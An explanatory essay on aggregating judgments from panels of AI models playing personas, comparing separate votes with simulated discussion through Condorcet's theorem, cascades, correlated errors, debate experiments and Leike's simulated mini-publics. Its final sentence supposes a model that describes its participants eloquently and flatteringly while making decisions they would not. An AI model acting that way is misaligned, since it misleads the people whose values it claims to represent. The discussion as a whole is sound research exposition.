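# Simulated deliberation or separate votes: combining the judgments of modelled people

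## What a panel of simulated people is, and two ways to get a verdict from it

A panel of simulated people is a group of AI models, each of which answers questions as a particular person or kind of person would. An AI system can consult such a panel when it needs to know what people would think of something but can't practically ask them. The members are often copies of one large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, and differ in the description each is given, such as an age and an occupation, a life story, or a record of earlier survey answers. This description is called a persona, and a model that answers under it is called a modelled judge.

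Suppose a neighbour complains in a building's group chat about a baby crying at night, and the baby's father asks the assistant that handles his messages to reply. The assistant drafts a reply that apologises, explains, and ends by suggesting earplugs. Forty households will read it, and the assistant cannot poll them all over one message, so it asks a modelled neighbour whether the reply would be welcome.

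One modelled neighbour can give an answer, but its quirks affect every decision it makes. Suppose it rates every slightly blunt message one point too low on a seven-point scale. In a single decision that hardly matters. Over a hundred such decisions the error adds up to a hundred points, all in the same direction, and the father's messages grow steadily more timid. If each one-point error were randomly up or down, the total would typically be about ten points, because most of the errors would cancel. When several judges rate each message, some too hard on bluntness and some too easy, their quirks can offset one another.

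People also simply disagree, and a single judge's verdict hides this. Gordon, Patel and colleagues point out in *Jury Learning* (2022) that up to a third of expert annotators disagree over an average example in tasks such as judging whether an online comment is toxic. A classifier that learns only the majority label reproduces the largest group's view.

### Building a modelled judge

The simplest way to simulate a person is to prompt a model. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tell the model that it is a South Korean citizen and list an age, sex, region, education, occupation and household, followed by a short narrative of the person's background. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024), a software library for simulated groups, starts from real survey records. It picks a respondent from the American National Election Studies, with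 probability proportional to the person's weight in the national sample, and turns that person's record into a prompt.

A fuller record costs more but makes a simulated judge more accurate. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and put the transcripts into the prompt. In the current revision of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, a judge built from demographics alone matched 60.4% of the person's answers to survey questions it had not seen. Guessing the most common answer every time would have scored 59.3%. Judges built from an interview matched 69.4%, and those built from an interview and survey answers matched 72.8%. The people themselves repeated 79.5% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later. Researchers dispute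 how faithful such judges are outside familiar surveys. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave each model its person's answers to more than 500 questions and found an average correlation of only 0.20 between the model's answers and that person's answers in new studies.

The third method is training. Gordon and colleagues train a model on each annotator's past labels so that it can predict how that same annotator would label a new comment. More often, "fine-tuning on people's answers" means training one model on many people's answers, then giving it information about the person it is meant to represent. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a single model on critiques that 1,828 people had written of draft statements. They then tested it on 462 other people, giving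 it only an opinion each person had written on the question at hand. The fine-tuned model of Park and colleagues, which reached 75.2%, was likewise trained on other participants' answers and took the person's own interview and survey as input.

A modelled judge can return a choice, a rating or a text. Jang and colleagues make theirs pick one of two positions, presented in random order with no neutral option. Jarrett and colleagues have theirs write a few sentences of criticism. For 200 of their participants, Park and colleagues also asked how probable each possible answer was. The form limits how the judgments can be combined, because a program can count choices and average ratings but has no comparable way to add up reasons.

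Some systems deliberately present reasons without reaching a verdict. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies a design in which an assistant keeps perhaps a thousand simulated individuals, selects about ten whose views should represent the population on the question asked, and combines their answers into one reply without taking a vote. The original proposal, *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, defends this approach on the grounds that when a question of value has no established right answer, an assistant that steers the user to a conclusion reduces the user's agency. But the father's assistant must either post the message or hold it back, so it needs a verdict.

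### Five judges, polled separately

A panel might consist of a nurse who works nights, a retired teacher, a father of two, a student and the building's caretaker. In separate voting, the assistant writes one question ("How would you feel about this reply, from 1 to 7?") and sends it five times, each time with the draft message and a different persona. No judge receives another's answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this an ensemble.

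The father of two, the student and the caretaker each rate the message 5, the teacher gives it a 2 and the nurse a 1. The assistant then applies a fixed rule to these ratings. If the rule counts how many are above the midpoint of 4, the message goes out by three votes to two. If the rule takes the average, the result is 3.6, which is below the midpoint, and the message stays in the drafts folder. Polling people separately does not settle how much a strong objection should weigh against a mild approval, so the assistant's designers have to decide that in advance.

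Jury learning is a developed version of this procedure. A moderator of an online community allocates the jury's seats, for instance to six men and six women, and the program fills them with modelled annotators who fit. It predicts each juror's rating of the comment and averages the ratings. It repeats this many times with newly drawn jurors and reports the median of the averages, so that the result doesn't depend on a single draw. When Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators to compose juries, those juries changed the classification of 14% of the comments.

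### The same five judges in discussion

In simulated deliberation, the judges exchange messages before they vote. Jang and colleagues' protocol uses six agents, three on each side of a question. With five judges and the earplug message, it would run as follows.

1. Each judge votes privately. The count is three to two for posting.
2. The program draws a random speaking order. The first speaker, say the caretaker, receives the question and writes two to four sentences: the reply is polite, and people should expect babies in a building with families.
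3. The nurse speaks next. Her prompt contains the caretaker's turn, and she writes that with earplugs in she would sleep through her alarm. The program adds this to the transcript, and so on until all five have spoken.
4. Each judge votes privately again, with the whole transcript in view. The votes do not go into the transcript, so no later speaker can read them.
5. Two more rounds follow, in a new order each time, with a private vote after each.

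Suppose the student and the caretaker change sides during the discussion. The final vote is then four to one against posting, so the same panel reverses its verdict under the same majority rule. The final count doesn't show why the two switched. The nurse may have raised a point that the others had overlooked, or the two may have conformed, switching because other judges held a different view, regardless of those judges' reasons.

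Computer scientists usually study this kind of exchange as multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a number of rounds. The name makes it easy to confuse with two-sided debate, an older idea in AI safety for overseeing AI systems. In two-sided debate, two AI debaters argue for opposite answers and a judge, or a panel of judges, decides. One model would argue for posting the message and another against it, and neither would vote. The nurse, the teacher and the rest could still sit as the panel that decides, without talking to one another. We can therefore learn little about two-sided debate from evidence that multi-agent debate works well or badly.

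### What the designer of a discussion has to settle

The protocol above fixes several things that could be otherwise, and the results of experiments often turn on them.

The most basic choice is who sees what. Every judge in the earplug discussion reads everything. In Plurals, a designer can limit each agent to the last few responses, or set up a network in which only one agent's answer is shared with the others, which gives that agent extra weight. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a variant in which each agent sees only the answer just before its own, and another in which agents pass their reasoning to a moderator who opens the next round. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) includes a setting that shares agents' reasoning but withholds their conclusions, which is meant to keep agents from simply agreeing with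 one another's final answers.

Speaking order matters because everyone after the first speaker writes in reply to what has already been said. *When Order Matters* (2026) studies the resulting first-speaker bias. Order also matters in the system behind *Decision Protocols*, which falls back on the first agent's solution if the panel runs out of rounds without a decision.

The number of rounds to run depends partly on cost. In a pilot with three agents and 50 hard science questions, *When Order Matters* found that unanimity and accuracy rose steeply at first and had mostly levelled off by the fourth round. Kaesberg and colleagues, who used the older Llama 3 models and different questions, found that accuracy fell slightly with more discussion before the vote. Both studies could check answers against a key. There is no key for the earplug message, and a panel's verdict can still be wrong after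 it has stopped changing.

The final vote can be private, as in the protocol of Jang and colleagues, or each agent can declare in front of the others whether it agrees. Under a consensus rule, the agents keep negotiating until more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them share one answer. Under a voting rule, they can continue to disagree, and the vote count determines the answer. Kaesberg and colleagues found that consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38, but much of that gap arose because their agents could not vote until after the third turn. When the ballot let agents approve as many answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59% of those discussions ended without a decision.

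Whether forced agreement does harm seems to depend on the model's size. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports that consensus generally beat voting among larger models, where the pressure to agree worked like repeated peer review. Voting did clearly better among small models, because agents that had to agree tended to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was badly flawed. Agreement reached before the panel has weighed the relevant reasons is called premature consensus.

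### Quirks that cancel and mistakes that do not

The argument for a panel rested on quirks offsetting one another, and that works only for some errors. Write a judge's rating as

r = t + b + e

where t is the rating that the real neighbours would give on average, b is an error that every judge on the panel makes, and e is an error peculiar to this one. The last term is idiosyncratic error. Average the ratings of many judges and it shrinks towards zero, provided that the quirks are independent and lean in no particular direction. The middle term, b, is shared error, and it comes through the average whole. If the underlying model overrates politeness by one point, five judges will be one point too high, and so will five hundred.

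Shared error is large in the panels that researchers have measured. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten AI judges comparing pairs of answers carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Even three leading models from three companies, which were right 91 to 93% of the time, made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. None of these judges played a particular person, so the figures do not carry over directly to personas. But a persona changes only the description in the prompt, not the underlying model, and all five neighbours may well run on the same model.

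Discussion complicates the distinction between idiosyncratic and shared mistakes. If the judges vote separately, a mistake that only the caretaker makes is idiosyncratic. Once it appears in a discussion transcript, the other judges can correct it, but they can also adopt it and make it a shared mistake.

### Three positions

Another approach is to ask the neighbours themselves and use AI only to draft. Jarrett and colleagues describe a procedure in which three to five people each write an opinion and an AI mediator drafts a statement meant to win the group's agreement. Each person then criticises the draft without seeing what the others wrote, and the mediator revises it.

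Supporters of separate voting want to keep the judges' errors as independent as possible, and they think any message between judges can spread one judge's error to the rest. Opponents think a vote without discussion wastes what is most useful in a panel, which is that the nurse knows something about earplugs that the student has never had to consider. This is the reasoning behind alignment researcher Jan Leike's proposal to simulate whole mini-publics, which are small, representative groups of citizens who study and discuss a question before judging it.

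The case for involving real people starts with their ability to say when they have been misunderstood. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) note that the people behind a simulation cannot see or correct what the models say on their behalf. Mediation, they note, keeps people involved but takes time and attention, which limits how many can take part and how often.

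## The case for counting separate judgments

The main argument for polling judges separately goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet studied groups that settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. His jury theorem assumes that each voter is right more often than wrong and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority's chance of being right then rises as the group grows, approaching certainty. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* traces much of the confidence in panels of language models to this result.

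Suppose that each judge is right 70% of the time. For the earplug message, the right verdict could be the one that most of the forty households would give. A panel of five, deciding by majority, is right 84% of the time: exactly three judges are right in 30.9% of cases, exactly four in 36.0%, and all five in 16.8%. A panel of eleven is right 92% of the time, and a panel of a hundred and one would be wrong less than once in ten thousand decisions. The whole gain comes from the judges making mistakes on different questions, since none of them has learned anything from the others.

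By the same arithmetic, a panel of bad judges is right less often than one of them alone. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a panel of five is right 32% of the time and a panel of eleven 25%. The requirement is milder when there are more than two possible answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that the most popular answer becomes reliable in a large enough panel as long as each judge is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one, even if each is right less than half the time. But the panel may have to be large. If there are four options, and each judge has a 40% chance of picking the right one and a 20% chance of picking each wrong one, the guarantee applies only to panels of more than a hundred.

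Competence is a property of the judges, but independence depends partly on the procedure.

### What happens when the judges vote aloud

Now the same judges announce their votes in turn. Each has a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and votes for whichever verdict is more likely given that impression and the votes so far. If both verdicts are equally likely, the judge follows their own impression.

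The caretaker votes first, with only his own impression to go on, and votes to post the message. The teacher goes second. If her impression agrees with his vote, she votes the same way, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and she follows her own. Suppose she also votes to post. The nurse thinks the message should stay in the drafts folder, but she has now heard two votes for posting, each as good a guide as her own impression. Posting is more likely to be right, so she votes for it. The student can work out that the nurse would have voted to post whatever she thought, so her vote gives him no information. He is in the same position she was in, so he votes to post too, as will everyone after him.

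Economists call this an information cascade, a name that goes back to a 1992 paper by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. It starts as soon as one verdict is two votes ahead. The first two judges are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they split, their votes cancel, and the third judge starts afresh. So the cascade settles on the wrong verdict with probability

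0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.16

and nearly 99% of groups are in a cascade by the tenth vote. Adding judges after that changes nothing. A thousand judges who vote aloud are wrong about as often as five who vote in private, while eleven in private are wrong half as often.

*A normative theory of luck* distinguishes two reasons why people set aside their private beliefs: they think others know more, or they feel uncomfortable going against the crowd. The first reason is enough to produce a cascade, so one can form even when nobody is timid or careless.

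An important limitation of the model is that its judges share their votes but not their reasons. If the nurse had said that earplugs would make her sleep through her alarm, the student would have had her information as well as her vote, and the cascade might have stopped there. A discussion is therefore less prone to cascades than a public show of hands, but it still relies on the nurse raising her point after she has concluded that the others are probably right.

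### People who see one another's answers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested this kind of influence on 144 students in Zurich. The students were split into twelve groups of twelve and sat in isolated cubicles. They answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. On two questions they saw the group's average after every round, on two they saw everyone's individual estimates, and on two they saw no one else's estimates. They earned money for accurate estimates but not for agreeing with each other.

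When students in a study by Lorenz and colleagues could see what others had answered, their estimates drew together, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The true value also moved towards the edge of the group's range. The study scored each group from 6, when half the estimates lay on either side of the true value, down to 0, when the true value lay outside all of them. Seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one point. It also made the students more confident.

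A simple identity explains how this can happen. If we measure errors as squared distances, then

error of the group's average = average error of its members − diversity of their estimates

Suppose the real neighbours would rate a message 4 on average, and two judges rate it 3 and 7. The judges' mean is 5, so the panel is off by one. Each judge then sees the other's rating and moves halfway towards the mean, to 4 and 6. Both judges are now more accurate, and their average squared error drops from 5 to 2. But their diversity also drops, from 4 to 1, and their mean is still 5, so an assistant that averages their ratings is still off by one.

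In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed proportions on a scale of 0 to 100. Their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 once they had seen one another's answers, and then to 9.8. This benefited the individual guessers, but these figures don't show whether the average of the six guesses improved.

The Zurich result also has limits. The students exchanged numbers without reasons, on questions that few of them could answer precisely, and the harm was smaller on easier questions. Lorenz and colleagues had to choose their averaging rule carefully, because independent answers are of little use if they are combined poorly. A few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary mean for the murder question up to 838, when the true figure was 198. The geometric mean, which reduces the effect of such outliers, was 174. Across all the questions,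 the ordinary mean beat an individual's first estimate only 21% of the time, while averaging on a logarithmic scale beat it 77% of the time.

Later work doesn't support the general conclusion that social influence makes group judgments worse. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes the earlier findings as conflicting, with benefits in some studies and herding in others. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced results from a previous experiment in a mathematical model and concluded that the effect depends on the group's initial diversity and accuracy. I read Lorenz and colleagues as showing that even very mild influence can reduce a group's diversity without any benefit, not that it usually does.

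Face-to-face discussion also risks group polarisation, the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further that way after talking to one another. In a Colorado experiment, Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had small groups from liberal Boulder and from conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Participants recorded their views privately before and after the discussions. The Boulder groups moved to the left, the Colorado Springs groups moved to the right, and opinions within the groups became more alike.

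One explanation is that a group with a leaning produces mostly arguments for that leaning, so its members hear few arguments against it. Another is that people adjust their position to stay in good standing with the rest. The first could apply to simulated judges even if the second does not. If four of the five neighbours mildly dislike the earplug message, the group will mostly write reasons against it, and some ratings may drop from 3 to 2. The reasons may be good ones, so the shift might be justified. But its direction would depend on which five personas the program happened to draw, and averaging five separate ratings would not magnify the effect of that chance draw.

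### Why an exchange of answers may add nothing on average

Evidence about students and citizens can only suggest what language models will do. Choi and colleagues study the models directly, using experiments and a mathematical account of multi-agent debate.

In their account, an agent's belief consists of one count for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5, or 60%. When it reads a peer's answer, it adds one to the count for that answer. Suppose it reads the answer of one peer that is also right 60% of the time.

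- With probability 0.6 the peer gives the right answer. The counts become 4 to 2, and the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 4/6, about 0.67.
- With probability 0.4 the peer gives the wrong answer. The counts become 3 to 3, and the belief falls to 0.5.

The expected belief after reading is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, the same as before. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. It goes up and down, but the amount the gambler can expect to have stays the same however long they play.

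The general proof follows the same steps. Say the agent holds *a* counts for the right answer out of *s* in total, and reads *m* answers that are right with average probability *q*. Its expected new belief is

(a + mq) / (s + m)

which equals the old belief, a/s, if q is equal to a/s. This is the symmetry condition that the proof needs: an agent's belief must match the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read one another meet the condition in every round, because they start with the same counts and add the same answers to them.

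Where the condition fails, an individual agent's expected belief can rise or fall. For our agent with 3 counts to 2, it would rise to about 0.63 after reading one peer that is right 80% of the time, and fall to 0.57 after reading one that is right 40% of the time. But Choi and colleagues show that if everyone reads everyone and all the agents hold equally many counts, the group's average belief is still a martingale, so it isn't expected to change. Two agents with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 and five counts each would move, in expectation, to about 0.74 and 0.46, which leaves their average at 0.6.

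The theorem is about the average agent's accuracy, but the assistant acts on the majority vote, which can become less accurate while the average agent's accuracy stays the same. For example, if five agents with counts of 3 to 2 vote before reading anything, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If each agent then reads all five answers and votes again, each is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 66.7% of the time. Condorcet's arithmetic depends on independent votes, and the second votes are less independent because chance results in the first round affect all of them.

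The martingale result depends on the assumption that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive to whoever reads them. If right answers tend to come with better explanations, and the readers can tell, belief will drift towards the truth. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set the martingale result beside a rival theorem in which debate beats the vote under certain conditions. Weighting answers by confidence would also break that assumption. To estimate how much there is to gain, Choi and colleagues rigged the debate so that any agent that reached the right answer kept it. With five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over seven tests was between 82 and 84%, against 77% for the plain vote. No real panel can do this, because it requires the answer key, but it does show that the exchanged answers contained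 useful material that the agents were poor at recognising.

### Debate against the vote in experiments

For the unrigged comparison, Choi and colleagues had the agents answer once and took a majority vote. The agents then spent two, three or five rounds reading one another's answers and revising their own before voting again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two-round debates in which every agent read every other agent's answers.

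| Panel | Test | One agent | Vote without debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B | Average of seven tests | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B | Average of seven tests | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| Five copies of Qwen2.5-32B | School mathematics | 75.7 | 94.3 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with professional personas | School mathematics | 80.5 | 93.7 | 80.3 |
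| Qwen2.5-7B with professional personas | Professional medicine | 78.9 | 82.4 | 84.2 |

Debate beat the single agent in most of these cases, but it rarely beat the vote that the same agents cast before debating. More rounds tended to lower the score. Qwen's average after five rounds was 70.5%, below that of a single agent. With three copies of GPT-4, a much stronger model, voting and debate scored nearly the same. On common-sense questions, for example, the vote scored 87.2% and a two-round debate 87.8%.

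However, much of the vote's average lead comes from arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five tests combined, the two-round debate scored slightly higher than the vote with Qwen (70.3% to 69.1%) and slightly lower with Llama (64.7% to 66.1%). The medical panel, whose members included a doctor and a psychologist, also did a little better after debating. The case against debate is therefore strong for calculation but much weaker for judgment.

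In the test closest to a question of values, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and less harmful, and their answers were compared with human annotators' choices. Qwen's vote agreed with the annotators 48.7% of the time and Llama's 49.7%, no better than chance. GPT-4's vote agreed 56.1% of the time, and debate changed that by less than two points. Under Condorcet's theorem, adding judges that are right only half the time doesn't make the majority more accurate, and such judges also have little to pool in a discussion.

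The experiments also fit the martingale account only in part. On most tests the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, as predicted, but on formal logic Qwen's agents fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds. On arithmetic they averaged 54% after the first exchange, although a single agent scored 81% alone. The theorem predicts no loss on average, so reading other agents' work must have reduced accuracy in a way that simple counting doesn't capture.

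Earlier studies may have found debate better partly because of scoring errors. When Choi and colleagues rescored their school mathematics results with the answer-reading program from an earlier debate study, debate beat the vote by 75% to 67%. When they told the agents to put their final answer in a fixed format, so that the program stopped misreading correct answers, the vote won by 94% to 89%.

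### Spending the same on both

Another part of the answer is the number of model calls. A debate among three agents over three rounds takes nine calls. Researchers often compared it with a single call, so some of its advantage could come simply from asking nine times. By Condorcet's arithmetic, a majority vote among nine judges who are each right 70% of the time is right 90% of the time, without any discussion. A fair test gives both procedures the same number of calls, so this debate should be compared with a vote among nine separate answers. If anything, the comparison by Choi and colleagues favoured debate, since the vote used five calls and a two-round debate used fifteen.

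Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran the matched comparison on 23 models whose files anyone can download. Across four tests of mathematics, academic knowledge and common sense, a single agent averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4%, and a vote among nine separate answers 84.8%. Debate corrected errors, and almost all of its benefit came from the first exchange of answers. Voting produced about the same gain without any exchange. When teams of three different models debated, they scored about one point lower than a vote among nine answers from the same three models.

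Comparing debate and separate voting at the same number of model calls still favours debate, because each agent in a debate has to reread what the others wrote. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate processed 3.4 times as much text as the separate vote and took 1.6 times as long. They also warn that such experiments can mislead. Debate at first seemed to trail by 1.8 points because long transcripts exceeded the amount of text that some models could read. Once they fixed this, the two procedures were level.

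Other comparisons have mixed results. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, gave a three-way vote and a two-agent debate the same output limit. With Llama 3.1 8B, debate scored 43.7% to the vote's 40.3% on questions that require several facts, but 60.7% to the vote's 83.3% on school mathematics. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found no gain from debate among copies of small models, but *MADIAVE* (2025) reports that debate beat a majority vote at inferring a product's unstated attributes when each method used ten calls. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) describes a debate with a memory of past cases and estimates of confidence that outscored nine separate answers on all three models tested.

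Other methods can beat voting at equal cost. But the matched experiments show that a plain exchange of answers usually helps no more than spending the same money on more separate votes, so a designer who wants discussion should have to show what it adds.

### Eleven judges who are worth two

All of this assumes that judges polled separately are independent. Judges who share errors are not independent, and polling them separately does not remove those errors. This is the most serious objection to separate voting, and a short formula shows how much shared error reduces the benefit of separate votes.

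Let *n* be the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between the errors of any two of them, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey statistics. It gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary by chance as much as the average of these correlated ones. Eleven judges with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.4) = 2.2 independent judges, and a hundred are equivalent to about 2.5. The result cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is 2.5 however many judges are added.

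A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged how pairs of sentences relate, scored against the majority answer of a hundred human annotators. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, which would almost never happen with independent judges. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers did not change the effective number of votes, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced it slightly. People also share errors, but fewer of them. By the same formula, ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

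Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested up to 32 models and still found only about two effective votes. They also measured how closely the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion on each item, which suits a panel of simulated people better than counting right and wrong answers. On this measure, the 32 models did as well as between two and four people picked at random, and the panels had already reached about 95% of the best result that adding more such judges could achieve.

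Different personas may not help much. When Ferreira and colleagues gave debating agents increasingly different personas, the agents did not disagree more often in the first round. Those personas were styles of thinking, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, rather than descriptions of real people. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which is closer to the case here, put survey questions to about 8,000 personas on each of two models. One model's answers followed an age stereotype, and the other's errors suggested a tendency to agree, so averaging over thousands of personas did not remove each model's own biases.

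Changing the model reduces the correlation between judges' errors more than changing the prompt does, but the errors remain correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Yet their majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models worth 3.8 votes. The effective number of votes describes how much independent evidence a panel contains, but the accuracy of the judges needs a separate check.

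A small panel of separate voters is nearly as good as a large one. In *Nine Judges*, the first five judges supplied 90% of the independence of all nine. An assistant with money for fifty calls would do better to spread them over different models, or to build five judges from better records, than to write fifty personas for one model. It should also treat a unanimous vote as much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

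Discussion starts with the same 2.2 effective votes and can reduce that number, since judges who read one another tend to err together more. If their correlation rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the eleven judges would be worth only 1.2 votes. But the objection does weaken the case for keeping judges apart, especially when they are very alike. Eleven judges with a correlation of 0.9 are worth only 1.1 votes before they begin, so discussion can reduce their independence very little.

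A vote can't correct an error that all the judges share, because a unanimous mistake looks just like a unanimous success. Debate may not correct it either. Hu and colleagues tested Llama on 300 questions that require several facts, and all three voters agreed on 127 of them. Debating those 127 questions corrected 17 wrong answers and spoiled 18 right ones. *Remember and Reweight* looked at questions that most agents had initially answered wrong. With a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, all three debate methods it compared scored below 10% on the economics questions in that set. When only some of the judges make an error, the others can object to it. But if all five neighbours run on a model that treats any polite message as welcome, perhaps none of them will mention the earplugs.

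## The case for discussion among simulated people

Separate voting adds up the neighbours' opinions as they stand. But people often work out what they value by dealing with one another, and they may not keep an opinion once someone challenges it. If the assistant wants to know what the neighbours would think after hearing each other out, it can't rely on a poll of their first reactions.

### What people would want if they had grown up together

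The best-known version of this idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what goal to give an extremely powerful AI. It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond, which is actually in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew better. The essay extends this to everyone, proposing that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together", and act where those wishes agree.

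Yudkowsky explains that the last clause tells the AI to model people as they would develop together, not as they would if each made all their decisions alone in a padded cell. People predictably influence each other, so a model without that influence would be less realistic. He also wants the model to include the social forces that make people nicer.

A simpler plan would extrapolate each person alone, with all the relevant facts and plenty of time to think, and merge the results afterwards. The clause adds the concern for each other that people might develop by living together. Extrapolated alone, the student could know that the nurse would sleep through her alarm with earplugs in, but not care whether she sleeps. After ten years as her neighbour, he might care a good deal. Merging the separate results can only weigh his wish against hers, without giving him the concern for her that he would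 have developed.

The order may also affect how much people agree. People who reflect alone for a long time could drift further apart than people who argue along the way, which would leave the AI with fewer shared wishes to act on. In Yudkowsky's account, the strength and clarity of a preference also count, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Living with others can make people worse as well as nicer, and he allows that the AI may judge some social influences not worth extrapolating.

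Yudkowsky's idea of people growing up together supports simulated discussion only loosely, because five modelled neighbours who exchange a few short messages have not grown up together. He thought social interaction was probably too complex to predict in practice, though no more so than one person's volition. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists full knowledge, faster thinking, and better self-knowledge and self-control, but not growing up together.

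### Leike's simulated mini-publics

In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (March 2023), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described a system that a company could build with existing language models. He begins by observing that aligning a chatbot with one user leaves open questions that affect everybody, such as whether it should refuse to tell racist jokes and how it should answer questions about abortion. Technology companies mostly decide such things themselves, and Leike worried that they would end up doing so based on commercial incentives.

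A company could put these questions to a real mini-public, but Leike estimates that a reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. It cannot pay that for each of the millions of small judgments that go into training a model, so he proposes a cheap approximation in four steps.

1. Collect questions of value, such as how a chatbot should answer a particular difficult prompt. Staff choose them for variety and difficulty, and leave out questions that take only knowledge or calculation.
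2. Record people deliberating. Participants from varied backgrounds study a question with an AI assistant that looks up facts, discuss it with one another, and reach a compromise or a decision. Each also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shaped their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate these participants. It learns to predict what each of them said and decided, given that person's background text.
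4. Simulate. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds discuss it, and a rule turns the discussion into an answer.

Leike considers a version without discussion, in which participants each form an opinion alone and write it down, and someone else combines them. He expects discussion to matter because it lets people explore one another's views and learn which compromises are feasible. When the judges vote on the earplug message, they can only choose to post it or hold it back. The nurse might be happy with the message if it stopped before the last line, and the others might not mind losing that line, but the assistant can't learn this from five votes on the original draft. It could ask each judge for an edit as well as a vote, but it would then have to show each edit to the other four to find out whether they accept it, which is already a rudimentary discussion.

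Leike suggests three rules for the final step. The simulated people could talk until they reach a compromise, though one may not exist. They could read the whole discussion and take an ordinary vote, which tends to override minorities with strong views. Or they could use quadratic voting, in which each person has a budget of credits and *n* votes on one question cost *n*² credits. Four neighbours who mildly favour the message might spend one credit each and cast four votes between them, while the nurse could spend 25 credits and outvote them with five. Real voters could trade votes illegally, but a program can stop simulated voters from doing so.

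Leike also offers three ways to tell whether the imitation works:

- The standard measure in training is how well the model predicts the recorded text. He thinks this is uninformative, because it mostly rewards getting individual word choices right.
- The participants can score how well the model represents their values and their way of deliberating.
- The company can run real mini-publics on the same questions and compare the decisions. This is closest to what matters, and it is also the most expensive.

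The third is the most important to require, because a model could produce an eloquent, flattering description of its participants and still make decisions that they would not.

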